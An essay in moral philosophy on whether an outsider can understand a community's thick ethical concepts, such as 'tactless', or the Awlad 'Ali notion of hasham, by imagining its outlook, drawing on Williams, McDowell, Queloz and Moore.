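# Understanding a community's thick ethical concepts by imagining its outlook

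## Thick concepts and the observer who does not share them

Thick ethical concepts describe and evaluate at the same time. Someone who calls an act cruel or a remark rude criticizes it and also gives some idea of what it was like. Philosophers contrast these with thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, which evaluate but describe very little. Many thick concepts belong to the outlook of a particular community, and people elsewhere may find them puzzling or repugnant. The English philosopher Bernard Williams held that an outsider can understand such a concept without adopting it, provided the outsider imaginatively enters the outlook of the people who use it. It is less clear than it looks what this involves and how anyone would do it.

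### What makes a concept thick

Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, illustrates the contrast between thin and thick concepts with a person called Maddy. If we hear that Maddy is bad, we learn that the speaker disapproves of her but little else, since people can be bad in many ways. Hearing that she is wicked gives us a better sense of how she tends to act and how she treats others. "Selfish" is also more specific than "bad". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a bad act can count as selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of other people to some degree. Thick concepts also occur outside morality. We call people gullible or open-minded to assess them as thinkers, and we call a work of art banal to criticize it.

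Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have taken it from "thick description", a phrase of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's that Clifford Geertz had already brought into anthropology. Ryle meant a description of what people do that mentions their intentions and purposes as well as their bodily movements, but need not include any evaluation. The distinction is older than the label, since R. M. Hare had separated much the same two groups of words in 1952, calling them "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative.

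For Williams, a thick concept is both world-guided and action-guiding. It is world-guided because the facts can show that someone has misapplied it. It is action-guiding because, when it applies, someone often has a reason to do something, though other reasons may outweigh that one. A. W. Moore, in the commentary at the back of Williams's book, gives infidelity as an example. If I say that you have been unfaithful, I censure you, but I also say something plainly false if you have not broken any agreement.

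Philosophers dispute how to distinguish thick concepts from thin ones. A moral realist, who thinks that there are facts about what is good, can argue that thin concepts are world-guided too. Kirchin denies that thick concepts are a mixture of description and evaluation. On his view, "wicked" is as purely evaluative as "bad", only more specific. The difference between thick and thin is easy to recognise but hard to analyse, and examples clarify it better than any definition does.

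### The point of a concept, and whose concept it is

The extension of a concept is everything to which it correctly applies. The extension of "courageous" includes every courageous act, even those nobody has heard of yet, so a person who has only memorized a list of past examples does not yet know the extension. That person still needs a way to apply the concept to new cases.

According to Williams and several others, a thick concept's evaluative point guides people in applying it to new cases. Queloz (2019), in *The points of concepts*, defines this point as the needs, interests and values that make up the viewpoint from which people apply the concept. For example, the concept *rude* reflects people's concern with being treated with respect, and anyone who shares that concern will usually notice rudeness without having to work it out.

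A concept's evaluative point is easily confused with its usefulness, which Queloz calls its practical point. The concept of truthfulness, for example, helps a society pool information, but people who value truthfulness are mostly not thinking of that benefit when they admire an honest answer. They think honesty is good in itself. A visitor could know all about the social benefit and still have no feeling for what these people admire. People who value truthfulness also do not need a theory of the concept. Queloz compares them to someone dying of thirst, who can recognise water without an account of what the concept of water is for.

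Here, an insider is a member of a community who uses its concept sincerely. An observer is someone outside the community who is trying to understand the concept but has not adopted it. A devout believer who winces at a joke and calls it blasphemous is an insider to the concept of blasphemy. An atheist friend who can predict which jokes will make the believer wince is an observer, and may be a very good one. Only the insider endorses the concept, that is, holds its evaluation as their own, so that it bears on what they think and do. Consideration for a friend's feelings aside, the believer therefore has a reason not to tell the joke that the atheist lacks.

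Queloz recounts an example of withheld endorsement. When a judge asked Oscar Wilde whether he denied that his novel was blasphemous, Wilde answered that "blasphemy" was not one of his words. He was declining to think in those terms at all, rather than disputing whether the word applied to his novel.

### Williams's observer

Williams developed his proposal against prescriptivism, the theory of moral language that Hare had made famous. On the prescriptivist account, a thick concept combines descriptive content with approval or disapproval, and the descriptive content alone settles what the concept applies to. For any thick concept, it should then be possible to make another that covers exactly the same things but expresses no approval or disapproval. An observer could learn that neutral substitute without caring about what the insiders care about.

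Following John McDowell, Williams saw no reason to believe that such a substitute must exist. McDowell had argued that someone entirely outside the insiders' evaluative outlook could not tell how they would apply the concept next. But Williams wrote that an insightful observer can come to understand and anticipate the use of a concept without sharing its users' values. The observer cannot, however, stand quite outside those values and treat the concept as an odd device for sorting neutral facts. To anticipate how people will use it, the observer has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". On the reading in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, an anthropologist studying the concept of chastity would have to imagine accepting its evaluative point, at least while anticipating what people will call chaste.

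Williams's observer can report and predict what insiders say, and even join their discussions of whether a concept applies to a new case. But the concept "may not really be his", Williams wrote. He compared it with the concepts of a religion or of witchcraft, which a visitor can follow closely without sharing the beliefs behind them.

This raises a puzzle about truth, which Williams set out with the example of a headman who says that a boy is F, where F stands for a local thick concept. If the observer thinks the headman has spoken truly, it seems to follow that the observer should be willing to say that the boy is F. But the observer will not say so, because F is not the observer's concept. Does that mean the headman's statement cannot be true?

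Williams answered with an imaginary example of school slang. The pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and everyone accepts that only members of the school may use the name. An outsider therefore cannot properly say, in his own voice, that Robertson is at Weeds. But he can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true, because the rule about who may use the name has no bearing on where Robertson is.

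The analogy is helpful but loose, as Williams acknowledged. The outsider at the school has another name for the building, but the observer of a thick concept has no other word that picks out the same things and is free of the interest that shapes the insiders' use. The observer has only a phrase like "what they call F". Williams thought that an observer who can use this phrase intelligently, on cases that nobody has explained, understands the concept.

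Williams was careful about how strongly he stated the whole claim. In 1985 he called it "very plausible" that some ethical concepts can be understood only in this way, and added that his argument hardly needed this to be more than possible. Ten years later he wrote that an observer would probably need to grasp a concept's evaluative point to apply the concept to a new sort of situation. The strongest version is in his 1996 essay "Contemporary Philosophy: A Second Look", which Queloz quotes. There Williams reports that it is increasingly accepted that nobody can understand a thick concept without grasping its point. He adds that someone can understand the concept without having adopted it, but must have "imaginatively identified, as an ethnographer does, with those who use it".

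The mention of ethnographers reflects what Williams elsewhere called an "ethnographic stance", in which someone understands a system of concepts from the inside while remaining aware that there are alternatives to it. A wholly unreflective insider does not need this awareness, but it matters as much to the stance as the inside view does, because an observer who lost it would be well on the way to becoming an insider.

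### Sharing an interest or imagining it

In a note to the 1985 book, Williams called the idea basically Wittgensteinian and recalled that he had first heard it from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch in a seminar in the 1950s. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, identify the seminar as "Analysis in Moral Philosophy", a class that Foot and Murdoch convened at Oxford with Basil Mitchell in the early summer of 1954. Williams never named the class. They infer this from Murdoch's teaching record, which shows only one class taught with Foot in that period.

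It was Wittgensteinian in its attention to how people "go on" from one use of a word to the next, and in the thought that a use of language normally has a point. Williams came to think that the Oxford philosophy of his youth had neglected this. He complained that its practitioners would take some distinction and put its nuances in order without asking what background made the distinction interesting to anyone.

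As Williams states the idea in the note, an observer may be unable to understand an evaluative concept without having "shared its evaluative interest". On a strict reading, the observer must actually care about what the insiders care about, so an atheist could not understand blasphemy. On a looser reading, the observer can share the interest temporarily, as a spectator with no stake in a match can be drawn into wanting one side to win. The wording fits both readings. It is also Williams's own, written some thirty years after the class, so it is poor evidence of what Foot or Murdoch would have said if a student had pressed them. Williams makes clear only in the main text of the book that he thinks imagining the interest is enough.

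Queloz favours the note. He argues that talk of "grasping" a concept's point suggests a reflective insight that one could write down, whereas what matters is whether one shares the relevant concerns or can imagine sharing them. He is right about "grasping", but "shared" invites the demand that observers adopt the community's values, which Williams wanted to avoid. The 1996 phrase, "imaginatively identified", is better than either, although it hardly explains what the identification involves.

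### Hasham among the Awlad 'Ali

Williams uses only the letter F for his concept, so a real example helps. *Hasham*, which English speakers usually translate as modesty, is a concept of the Awlad 'Ali, Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod lived in one of their communities and wrote about them in *Veiled Sentiments* (1986).

"Modesty" is a slightly misleading translation, because in English a modest person avoids boasting or wearing revealing clothes. In *Modesty Discourses*, Abu-Lughod (2005) defines modesty among the Awlad 'Ali as voluntary deference to social superiors, and treats sexual propriety as one aspect of that deference. She sets it within a code of honour that binds both sexes. Men's honour tends to take the form of valour and independence, and women's of modesty, but women and men are equally responsible for the honour of their families. For that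 reason she questions whether the demand for modesty is simply patriarchal.

The Awlad 'Ali admire independence, yet they can also see a woman's deference as honourable, partly because the independence that men prize is largely out of her reach. Descent runs through men, a wife goes to live with her husband's people, and her sons are her security in old age. But the code also prizes self-mastery, which goes with *'agl*, a word for social sense or reason, and a dependent person can show self-mastery. This is why it matters that the deference is voluntary. A woman who defers of her own accord shows command of herself and respect for an order she takes to be right, whereas mere submission would show that someone else is stronger. Sexual propriety fits the same pattern because, as *Veiled Sentiments* explains, the Awlad 'Ali social order rests on ties between men, and sexuality threatens it.

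Veiling also makes more sense when it is understood as deference. Abu-Lughod reports that in some of the Muslim communities ethnographers have studied, women veil only in public, while in others they veil or do not veil according to the relative status of the men they meet. According to a caption in *Veiled Sentiments*, a woman can also adjust her veil to show how socially comfortable she is. An observer who thinks of deference will expect a woman to cover before a man who ranks above her and to be more relaxed before one to whom she owes no deference. If the observer instead takes the veil to be a screen against male desire, he will have trouble explaining why status should matter, since men of low standing feel desire too.

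Expectations of modesty also depend on age and company. Across much of the Muslim world they are strictest for girls and younger women, and women who are very reserved in mixed company can be bold and coarse among themselves. One old woman of the Awlad 'Ali told Abu-Lughod a folktale about a heartless son, then explained that males have no compassion because they have no womb, and wiggled a finger to show how little they have instead.

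Modesty's evaluative point is different from what modesty does for the society. Some anthropologists argue that it preserves kin groups descended through men by keeping women from disturbing the bonds among brothers. They may be right, but that would be its practical point, and a woman can veil her face without ever having thought of it. The distinction is clear when the evaluative point changes but the clothing stays much the same. Abu-Lughod cites Saba Mahmood's work on women in the Egyptian mosque movement of the 1990s, who valued modesty as a way of coming closer to God, not for the sake of family honour. An observer who knew only what the women wore could easily mistake the two concepts for one.

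### Describe, join or imagine

An observer who wants to understand *hasham* might begin by describing who veils, before whom, at what age and in what company. But a short description may fit every case so far and fail on the next. Abu-Lughod encountered this problem with purity when she threw an item of women's clothing into a washtub of men's clothes. The women gasped, fished it out and scolded her. They did not mind washing the clothes of women past menopause with the men's, apart from underwear, so the natural description, that they wash men's and women's clothes separately, would be wrong. Their only explanation was "Men pray." For someone who already saw prayer, menstruation and pollution as connected, those two words covered the older women as well, since most of them also prayed regularly. A longer description could include the exception. McDowell's argument raises the question of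 whether any description could be long enough to make the outlook unnecessary.

The observer might instead join the community and come to hold its values. Many of Mahmood's subjects, for example, had grown up in more secular surroundings and felt that modesty did not come naturally to them, so they set out to acquire it by acting modestly and above all by veiling. Those who at first felt uncomfortable in the headscarf believed that in time they would feel uncomfortable without it. Someone who completes such training has what Moore calls an engaged grasp of the concept, a readiness to use it in their own thought and life. But this requires endorsing the community's values, which an observer may have good reason to refuse to do. In many cases joining is also impossible. Nobody can now live the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, as Williams remarked, because the societies in which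 those lives made sense no longer exist.

That leaves imagining the outlook without adopting it. Williams recommended this but gave no procedure for it. The closest thing to a procedure comes from simulation theory, which holds that we understand other people by running our own thinking and feeling on pretended starting points. For *hasham*, these would include living among one's husband's relatives, depending on them, and knowing that one's conduct can raise or lower the whole family's standing. The observer would then have to picture particular people entering the tent one by one, and notice whose arrival would make it feel right to reach for the veil.

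## What would count as mastering the concept

"Mastery" of a concept can refer to any of several abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others. Someone who can predict when an Awlad 'Ali woman will veil has learned something about *hasham*, but he may be unable to say why she veils before one man and not another, or what her neighbours would conclude if she did not. He may also not care whether she veils. Whether an observer can master a concept by imagining its users' outlook depends on which of these abilities we mean.

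### Seven abilities

The abilities are easiest to tell apart with a concept that most readers use sincerely. In *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, Davis (2022) gives the example of a colleague who has failed her driving test, which it would be tactless to mention to her. A visitor from a community that prizes candour and regards tact as a polite form of lying might want to understand what people here call tactless without wanting to become tactful himself.

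He can begin by learning to sort familiar cases, which takes only a good memory. Once people tell him that the remark about the driving test was tactless, he gives the right answer when the same remark comes up again. Sorting new cases is harder. Suppose someone loudly congratulates another colleague on passing her test while the one who failed sits at the next desk. Congratulations are usually kind, and nobody has mentioned the failure, yet most people would call this tactless too.

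Even a visitor who sorts cases well will make mistakes, and he may not be able to notice them himself. Abu-Lughod learned that she had put the wrong garment in the washtub only when the women gasped. If she had been able to notice the mistake herself, she would have pulled the garment out before anyone reacted.

Explaining a verdict is a further ability. "You mentioned her driving test" is a poor explanation, because mentioning it would be fine if she were joking about it herself. "She is still upset about it, and you rubbed it in" is better, because it also applies to the congratulations at the next desk.

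Mastering a concept could also mean knowing which inferences it licenses. If a remark was tactless, the speaker probably ought to apologise. He was also probably careless, since we would call the remark cruel if he had meant it to hurt. A person could apply a concept to the right things and still draw the wrong inferences. Queloz imagines a concept that people first used to pick out healthy food, but that a religious movement later took over, so that its users now conclude that the food is holy. An observer who thought the concept was still about health might classify every dish correctly but misunderstand most of what people said about the food.

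Insiders also argue about hard cases, such as whether it is tactless to tell a friend that the ending of his novel does not work when he has asked for your opinion but is plainly in despair. Davis notes that competent users of a concept can reasonably disagree about whether it applies, and that some philosophers think this is typical of evaluative concepts. Since insiders give more than one answer, a visitor can take part in such a dispute only by seeing what bears on the question, such as the friend's request, his despair, and whether there is still time to rewrite the ending.

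Finally, a person may be moved by the verdict. Someone who endorses the concept holds back a tactless remark, and feels embarrassed if it slips out. The visitor may hold it back too, but to avoid a scene.

Someone can be moved by a concept and still lack skill in applying it, so these abilities don't form a ladder with being moved at the top. A recent convert to tact, for example, might care about it intensely but be very bad at it, apologising for harmless remarks and hurting people when he apologises. The visitor, who has none of the convert's commitment, may be the better judge of what is tactless.

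### Which point must a user grasp?

Williams thought an observer has to grasp a concept's evaluative point. Other philosophers have also tied understanding a concept to grasping its "point", but they don't always mean the same thing by the word. Queloz distinguishes four senses.

A concept can have a practical point, which is its usefulness. The philosopher Edward Craig, for example, explained the concept of knowledge by people's need for information about their surroundings. A concept can also have an evaluative point, which for *tactless* would include a wish to spare other people needless embarrassment.

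Queloz uses "the animating point" to mean an aim that users consciously pursue in applying the concept and use to make sense of what they are doing. His model is checkmate, since someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't know he should be trying to trap the king is not yet playing chess. Similarly, the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson presents the point of equality as ending oppression.

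The inferential point of a concept is the most important thing that follows when the concept applies. Queloz takes his example from Michael Dummett, who imagined a badly taught pupil learning to sort arguments into valid and invalid. The pupil thinks of this as like sorting poems into sonnets and other poems. He doesn't realize that if an argument is valid and he accepts its premises, he has grounds for accepting its conclusion, which is the one inference that makes the classification worth learning.

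Queloz uses these distinctions to solve a puzzle. If nobody can master a concept without grasping its point, how could a philosopher tell competent users anything new by explaining that point? He answers that Craig was explaining the practical point, which users need not know. People used the concept of knowledge competently before Craig wrote about it.

Competent users must share or imagine the concerns that make up a concept's evaluative point, but they need not be able to state them. According to Queloz, our needs and values shape what we notice much as our eyes shape our field of vision, and requiring a conscious grasp of them would make using a concept seem more intellectual than it is.

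To master a concept that has an animating point, users must have that point in mind, though many concepts have none. Grasp of a concept's inferential point comes in degrees. Only experts can draw many of the inferences that follow from something's being silver, but it would be odd to say that no one else has mastered the concept.

It would be unfair to require the visitor to explain his verdicts before crediting him with the concept, because plenty of tactful people could not explain theirs. Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, appears to ask for more. He argues that a group singles out certain features of people and acts because it already has an interest in regulating how its members treat one another. On his view, nobody properly understands the resulting concept without grasping why the group singled out those features. If grasping why means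 being able to give the reasons, this requirement would disqualify many insiders, but if it is enough to be guided by the relevant interests, Pryor's view is close to Queloz's.

An observer still has a use for explanations that an insider doesn't need. Queloz's thirsty man recognises water without thinking about thirst. Someone who is not thirsty, and wants to see the landscape as the thirsty man does, must first find out that he should imagine being thirsty. Similarly, people who grew up with the concept of tact acquired its concerns without trying, but a visitor may need someone to explain them. Learning to state the concept's evaluative point may therefore help an observer master it, even though being able to state it is not part of mastery.

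### Engaged and disengaged grasp

A. W. Moore distinguishes between an engaged and a disengaged grasp of a concept. Someone with an engaged grasp of infidelity treats the fact that an act would be unfaithful as a reason not to do it. Someone with only a disengaged grasp can follow other people's use of the concept and knows that they treat such facts as reasons, but is not moved by them herself.

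In *Maxims and thick ethical concepts*, Moore (2006) used the distinction in an argument about Kant, who held that we should act only on maxims (roughly, principles of action) that we could will everyone to follow. Moore asked what a maxim is and why other kinds of resolution do not face the same requirement. He based his answer on Williams's idea of a thick concept and offered it as a reconstruction of Kant, somewhere between interpreting him and doing new moral philosophy.

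According to the philosopher Alan Thomas's *Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts*, a reply to Moore's paper of the same title, Moore accepts that there is no pure practical reason. He follows Williams in thinking that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with some motivation of their own. Moore softens this conclusion, which might seem to leave morality with very little hold on anyone, by adding that anyone who possesses a concept within a social practice already has certain commitments, including practical ones. He also sees living by concepts as continuous with our general effort to make sense of things. Thomas sets aside how faithful this view is to Kant and treats it as a position in its own right, one of the most interesting in current metaethics.

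Moore, as Thomas reports him, is talking about possessing a concept within a practice. Someone who takes part in a practice of keeping promises, and himself calls a promise binding, can hardly add that this has no bearing on what he should do. It does not follow that an outside observer who says only that the participants consider the promise binding takes on any commitment. Whether the observer possesses the concept is a separate question.

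### Using a concept without living by it

Queloz (2025) develops Moore's distinction at length in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*. He compares using a concept in an engaged way to looking at the world through a lens. Someone who uses *funny* this way just sees that some things are funny. If a dinosaur once stumbled comically, that was funny, even though no people were around to laugh. But we can also look at the lens itself, and notice that dinosaurs would not have had this concept and that it expresses something about human beings. To understand the concept when we look at it this way, we still have to know how things appear through it.

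Disengaged use is therefore more than mentioning a concept. A person who says "They have this idea of F, whatever that is" has mentioned F without using it. Queloz distinguishes engaged use, disengaged use, and not using the concept at all. An observer who moves from not using a concept to disengaged use takes what Queloz, following Williams, calls the ethnographic stance. People can also reach disengaged use by stepping back from a concept of their own to examine it, which Queloz calls the autoethnographic stance. A reader who has begun to wonder whether tact is a good thing has taken this stance. Such a reader has a lifetime of practice with the concept, which the outside observer lacks, but finds it harder to get enough distance from it.

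Queloz borrows from Moore the example of Shabbat, the Jewish sabbath. Someone new to Judaism can grasp what Shabbat means in the lives of people who keep it without keeping it herself. Her understanding has to be sympathetic in the way a sitar's "sympathetic" strings are, which sound without anyone plucking them. An engaged user also "identifies" with the concept, which for Queloz means that she lives by it and responds to its reasons in her own affairs.

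The terminology is awkward, because Williams says that the observer imaginatively *identifies* with insiders, and Queloz uses the same phrase for the ethnographic stance a page later. Only the word "imaginatively" distinguishes this from the identification that makes a user engaged. An observer who imaginatively identifies with insiders has the sympathy that Queloz describes, but is not engaged.

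The sympathy has to extend to motives. *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) describes the stance as imaginatively inhabiting a perspective that is motivational as well as conceptual. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz writes that people who step back from one of their own concepts should stay responsive "offline" to its reasons and to the feelings it arouses. An observer seems to need something similar. The visitor might feel a flicker of embarrassment when he imagines the scene at the office. The feeling could help him classify the scene, but it would not make him hold his tongue next time.

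Believers think an atheist's joke can be blasphemous, whoever tells it and whatever the teller believes. Disengaged users of the concept are liable to miss this. An atheist who notices that only some people think in terms of blasphemy may suppose that believers really mean "blasphemous for us". Queloz compares this mistake to that of a pupil who takes "2 + 2 = 4 for us" to be a sentence of arithmetic. It may be true that only people who use the concept recognise the reasons that go with it, but that is an observation about them and does not belong in an account of what they think. An observer who includes it there will draw the wrong inferences, for example that believers don't object to blasphemy among unbelievers.

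### Does the observer have the concept?

Queloz holds that an ethnographer can become an expert user of another culture's concept without making it her own. One could object that a person with no engaged grasp of a concept does not really have it. Dummett's pupil sorts arguments correctly but does not treat validity as a reason to accept anything, and we say that he has missed the point. By the same reasoning, an ethnographer who sorts remarks correctly but does not treat tactlessness as a reason to keep quiet would have missed the point too.

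Unlike the pupil, who has no idea that validity bears on what to believe, the visitor knows what people here take tactlessness to be a reason for. He can complete their reasoning, up to the conclusion that one should say nothing about the driving test, but he does not accept that conclusion. The pupil would be more like the visitor if he understood how valid arguments support their conclusions and still rejected the conclusions. We would then complain that the pupil was unreasonable, not that he failed to grasp the word "valid".

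Pryor's account suggests another argument for the objection. He holds that people disposed to make active use of a thick concept know through it that certain facts give them practical reasons, which other considerations may outweigh. The visitor does not know this about tactlessness, because he does not believe it. But he can lack this knowledge and still have the concepts needed to express it, just as someone who disbelieves a rumour may understand it as well as the people spreading it.

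The best evidence against the objection comes from people who once had an engaged grasp and have lost it. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, considers people who reflect on their evaluative outlook and find that they no longer have it. On Moore's account, they can no longer exercise the concepts that depended on that outlook, but they still understand both the outlook and the concepts, as a historian or an anthropologist might, and can even see that their former judgments amounted to knowledge. Consider a woman who grew up believing in chastity and has stopped. She can probably still say what she used to believe and which acts her parents would consider unchaste. If only engaged users had the concept, she would have lost this understanding along with her belief.

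Moore's wording also suggests why the question can seem hard to settle. The lapsed believer no longer has the concept of chastity if having a concept means being able to exercise it in one's own judgments, but she does have it if that means understanding the concept. The two sides may agree on everything she can and cannot do, and disagree only about what "have" means.

Kirchin reaches a similar result for observers who never shared the outlook. He separates appreciating why people make an evaluation from sincerely making it oneself, and illustrates this with an anthropologist who already has the concept *taboo*. She may meet people who apply the same concept to different foods, or people with a stranger concept, which Kirchin calls *schmaboo*. It resembles *taboo*, but it applies only to the activities of physically disabled people, lapses after dark and carries the death penalty. She would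 never adopt it, but she has *taboo*, and perhaps *blame* and *limit*, and so has the general interest in marking some conduct as unacceptable. She can use these to work out what *schmaboo* is for, partly by imagining and playing the part of someone who uses it. She also needs to understand the concept if she wants to criticize it or condemn the practice.

So the observer can have the concept without the commitment. But the commitment is not a separate part that one could remove while leaving everything else unchanged, as prescriptivists thought. Kirchin quotes an argument of Moore's against their view. If thick concepts were built that way, people who gave one up could go on making the same judgments with a purely factual counterpart, and would have lost very little. Kirchin adds that people do not even try to do this, because the evaluation was their reason for grouping those things together.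 The visitor has no factual counterpart of *tactless* either. He can use the concept because he imagines the concern that insiders actually have, and if he stops imagining it, he is left with a list of remarks that people have told him not to make.

Imagining a concern does not do everything that having it does. Tactful people care about other people's feelings all the time, which keeps them alert to what they are about to say. The visitor imagines caring only when he has some reason to, such as when someone asks him about a case. He might therefore judge correctly every remark described to him and still make a tactless one at lunch. His part in disputes is also limited. He can point out considerations that both sides have missed, but when the insiders have heard all the arguments and must decide how much their friend's despair should weigh against his right to an honest answer, the visitor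 has no say, because they are deciding how to treat one another.

The table shows which of the abilities imagination could supply in principle to an observer who does not endorse the concept.

| Ability | Example with *tactless* | Could imagination without endorsement supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting familiar cases | Remembering that the remark about the driving test was tactless | Yes, though memory is enough |
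| Sorting new cases | Seeing that the loud congratulations were tactless too | Yes |
| Noticing one's own errors | Wincing at one's own remark before anyone else does | In part, while the observer is imagining the concern |
| Explaining a verdict | Saying that she is still upset about the test | Yes, sometimes better than insiders can |
| Drawing the inferences | Concluding that the speaker was careless and owes an apology | Yes, as conclusions within the imagined outlook |
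| Taking part in disputes | Arguing over what to tell the novelist | In part: the observer can argue but has no say in the decision |
| Being moved by the verdict | Keeping quiet because the remark would be tactless | No, beyond a passing feeling |

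## Whether a description of the cases would do instead

Imagining other people's concerns takes time, and it is easy to get them wrong. An observer wouldn't need to do it if he could learn a thick concept from a description of the things it covers, the way a walker learns to tell oaks from beeches, without asking what the insiders see in them. Prescriptivists thought such a description must always exist. The best-known argument against them is in John McDowell's paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981).

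### McDowell's argument

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that value judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs about how things are. Prescriptivism is one version of it. As McDowell describes non-cognitivism, a person who calls an act courageous notices a feature of the act that would be there whatever anyone valued, and responds to it with admiration.

Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, complains that philosophers often invoke McDowell's argument but rarely spell it out. He reconstructs it from four premises:

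1. People genuinely apply at least some moral concepts. They can get them right or wrong, and are not just "sounding off".
2. If non-cognitivism is true, anyone who genuinely applies a concept is picking out a kind of thing that exists independently of what people value.
3. If a concept picks out such a kind, an outside observer could in principle learn its extension without trying to understand the insiders' values.
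4. For at least one moral concept that people genuinely apply, such an observer could not learn the extension, even in principle.

Suppose courage is a concept of the sort the fourth premise describes. Then it does not pick out a value-free kind of thing, because if it did, the observer could have learned which acts it applies to. So if non-cognitivism is true, people who call acts courageous are not genuinely applying a concept. But they are, so non-cognitivism is false.

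An observer wants to know whether he can learn the particular concept he is studying without thinking about the insiders' values. He need not care how the dispute over non-cognitivism ends. McDowell's argument doesn't answer his question, because it requires only that there be at least one concept nobody could learn in that way.

McDowell sees no difficulty in predicting the insiders' verdicts on new cases without sharing their admiration. He doubts only that anyone could predict them "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". A pacifist who finds military courage pointless, but asks soldiers what they see in it and thinks about their answers, is already making that attempt. McDowell's doubt is about an observer who records who ran forward, who ran back and who was hit, but never wonders why people admire some of these soldiers and not others.

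Hare thought that even this observer could predict how people will apply the concept. He imagined a hard-bitten man who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them. If the man met someone with slightly different but very similar qualities, Hare thought, he could easily predict that people would call this person kind too. Blomberg replies that Hare has assumed what he needed to prove, that we can pick out the qualities people call kind in purely descriptive terms.

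The difficulty is in the words "very similar". In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes an example of Kirchin's that shows this. It might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who badly wants it, but kind if we are protecting her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to give her the chocolate despite the risk to her teeth. The child with hurt feelings is very similar to the child without them. The hard-bitten man needs some idea of what people who value kindness care about to realise that this difference matters and the colour of her coat does not.

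Hare also thought his critics required the observer to esteem kindness himself, but McDowell and Williams both denied this. Blomberg has some sympathy with Hare's mistake, because neither of them explained clearly how someone can grasp an evaluation in imagination without either accepting it or replacing it with a neutral description. Queloz's later account of disengaged use partly explains this. Blomberg thinks the two sides are mostly relying on intuitions about what the observer could do, but he puts the burden of proof on Hare, whose claim has to hold for every thick concept, so that a single exception would be enough for McDowell.

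### Shapelessness

McDowell suggested that the observer would fail because there may be nothing for him to find. Blackburn, one of McDowell's non-cognitivist opponents, named this idea "shapelessness". A concept is shapeless if the things it covers share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Margaret Little, who points out that a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting to invite someone to a party. These acts are all cruel, but it is hard to say what else they share that isn't also true of a doctor hurting a patient during a spinal tap.

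Evaluative differences depend on other differences, a relation philosophers call supervenience. If two remarks are alike in every other way, including the circumstances, then one cannot be tactful and the other tactless. But this does not guarantee that all tactful acts resemble one another in some other way, so there may be no pattern to describe. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, notes that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, and also to stay in it and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone may be impolite, but it is tactful if he was about to make an embarrassing blunder.

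McDowell thought that inventing a neutral word for the tactful acts might not help, because people might have to learn what "tactful" means before they could learn the new word. As Roberts says, he was trying to remove a prejudice against the idea that evaluative concepts are shapeless, and there is no conclusive argument on either side. McDowell did not claim to have proved the idea.

Defenders of McDowell usually argue from examples. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, considers the rule that courageous acts are those that show strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in peace in a hospital and resolutely slaps every crying baby in the room satisfies the rule but is not courageous. We could add that the act must not be foolish or degrading, but that would put an evaluation into the rule. Similarly,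 Croom argues that flowers may be delicate because they are small, pale and fragile, but a small, pale, fragile piece of rotting flesh is not delicate.

Such examples are good evidence against short rules, but a defender of description can always propose a longer one. And for some concepts a short rule may be enough. Croom recounts an example from Allan Gibbard, another non-cognitivist, about an imaginary tribe called the Kumi. When the Kumi see someone kill an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is *gopa* and then glory in it. An observer could learn to spot these acts without understanding why the Kumi glory in them. He might be unsure only about an odd case, such as an archer who shoots from complete safety but has to cross enemy land to get home.

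### A rule for *hasham*

*Hasham* is harder than *gopa* to replace with a description of the cases. An observer who learns that veiling expresses deference might adopt the rule that a woman covers her face before men who rank above her, and use it for months without a mistake.

The observer cannot work out who "ranks above her" from age and descent alone if rank rests partly on honour, as the section title "Honor: The Moral Basis of Hierarchy" in *Veiled Sentiments* suggests. Suppose everyone knows that an older man from a leading family has run away from a fight. If only age and birth count, a young woman will still cover when he comes in. If disgrace counts too, she may not, or she may cover so carelessly that everyone notices. To predict what she will do, the observer needs to know how the Awlad 'Ali weigh cowardice against age, and he cannot learn that from his rule.

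The observer could rewrite the rule to say that a woman covers before men whom her people honour. This is still a description in one sense, since he can use it without honouring anybody. But it is not the neutral classification that prescriptivists promised. To apply it to a man he has not seen before, he must work out whether her people would honour that man, and this means trying to make sense of their admiration, which he was hoping to avoid.

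A rule that equates *hasham* with reserve can also go wrong among friends. The blog post *Bedouin Hasham in Lila Abu Lughod's Book, Veiled Sentiments* reports that social equals do not use *hasham* with one another, and that a woman who drops it with someone shows that she counts that person as part of her inner circle. The post is a reader's summary, so it is weak evidence about the Awlad 'Ali. But if it is right, an observer who has seen women mainly on formal visits, and has concluded that more reserve is always better, will think a woman who is stiff with her closest friend is behaving especially well, when the friend may be wondering what she has done to offend her.

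### Separating description from evaluation

Blackburn has two replies that bear on the observer. One is that evaluation may not be part of what thick terms mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, there are really only "loaded words", which have a descriptive meaning and which people commonly use to express an attitude. For example, we can use "frugal" to praise a careful saver or to complain about a dinner host. An observer could probably learn to recognise frugality without deciding whether it is a good thing.

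But a loaded word can still be hard for an observer to predict. Roberts discusses Blackburn's example of people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not sneer when calling Pavarotti fat, though he certainly was, because they found him so far from contemptible in other ways. An observer could find out who was fat by weighing people, but couldn't predict from weight alone whom the group would sneer at. So even if "fat" has a purely descriptive meaning, the speakers' attitude affects whom they apply the sneering word to.

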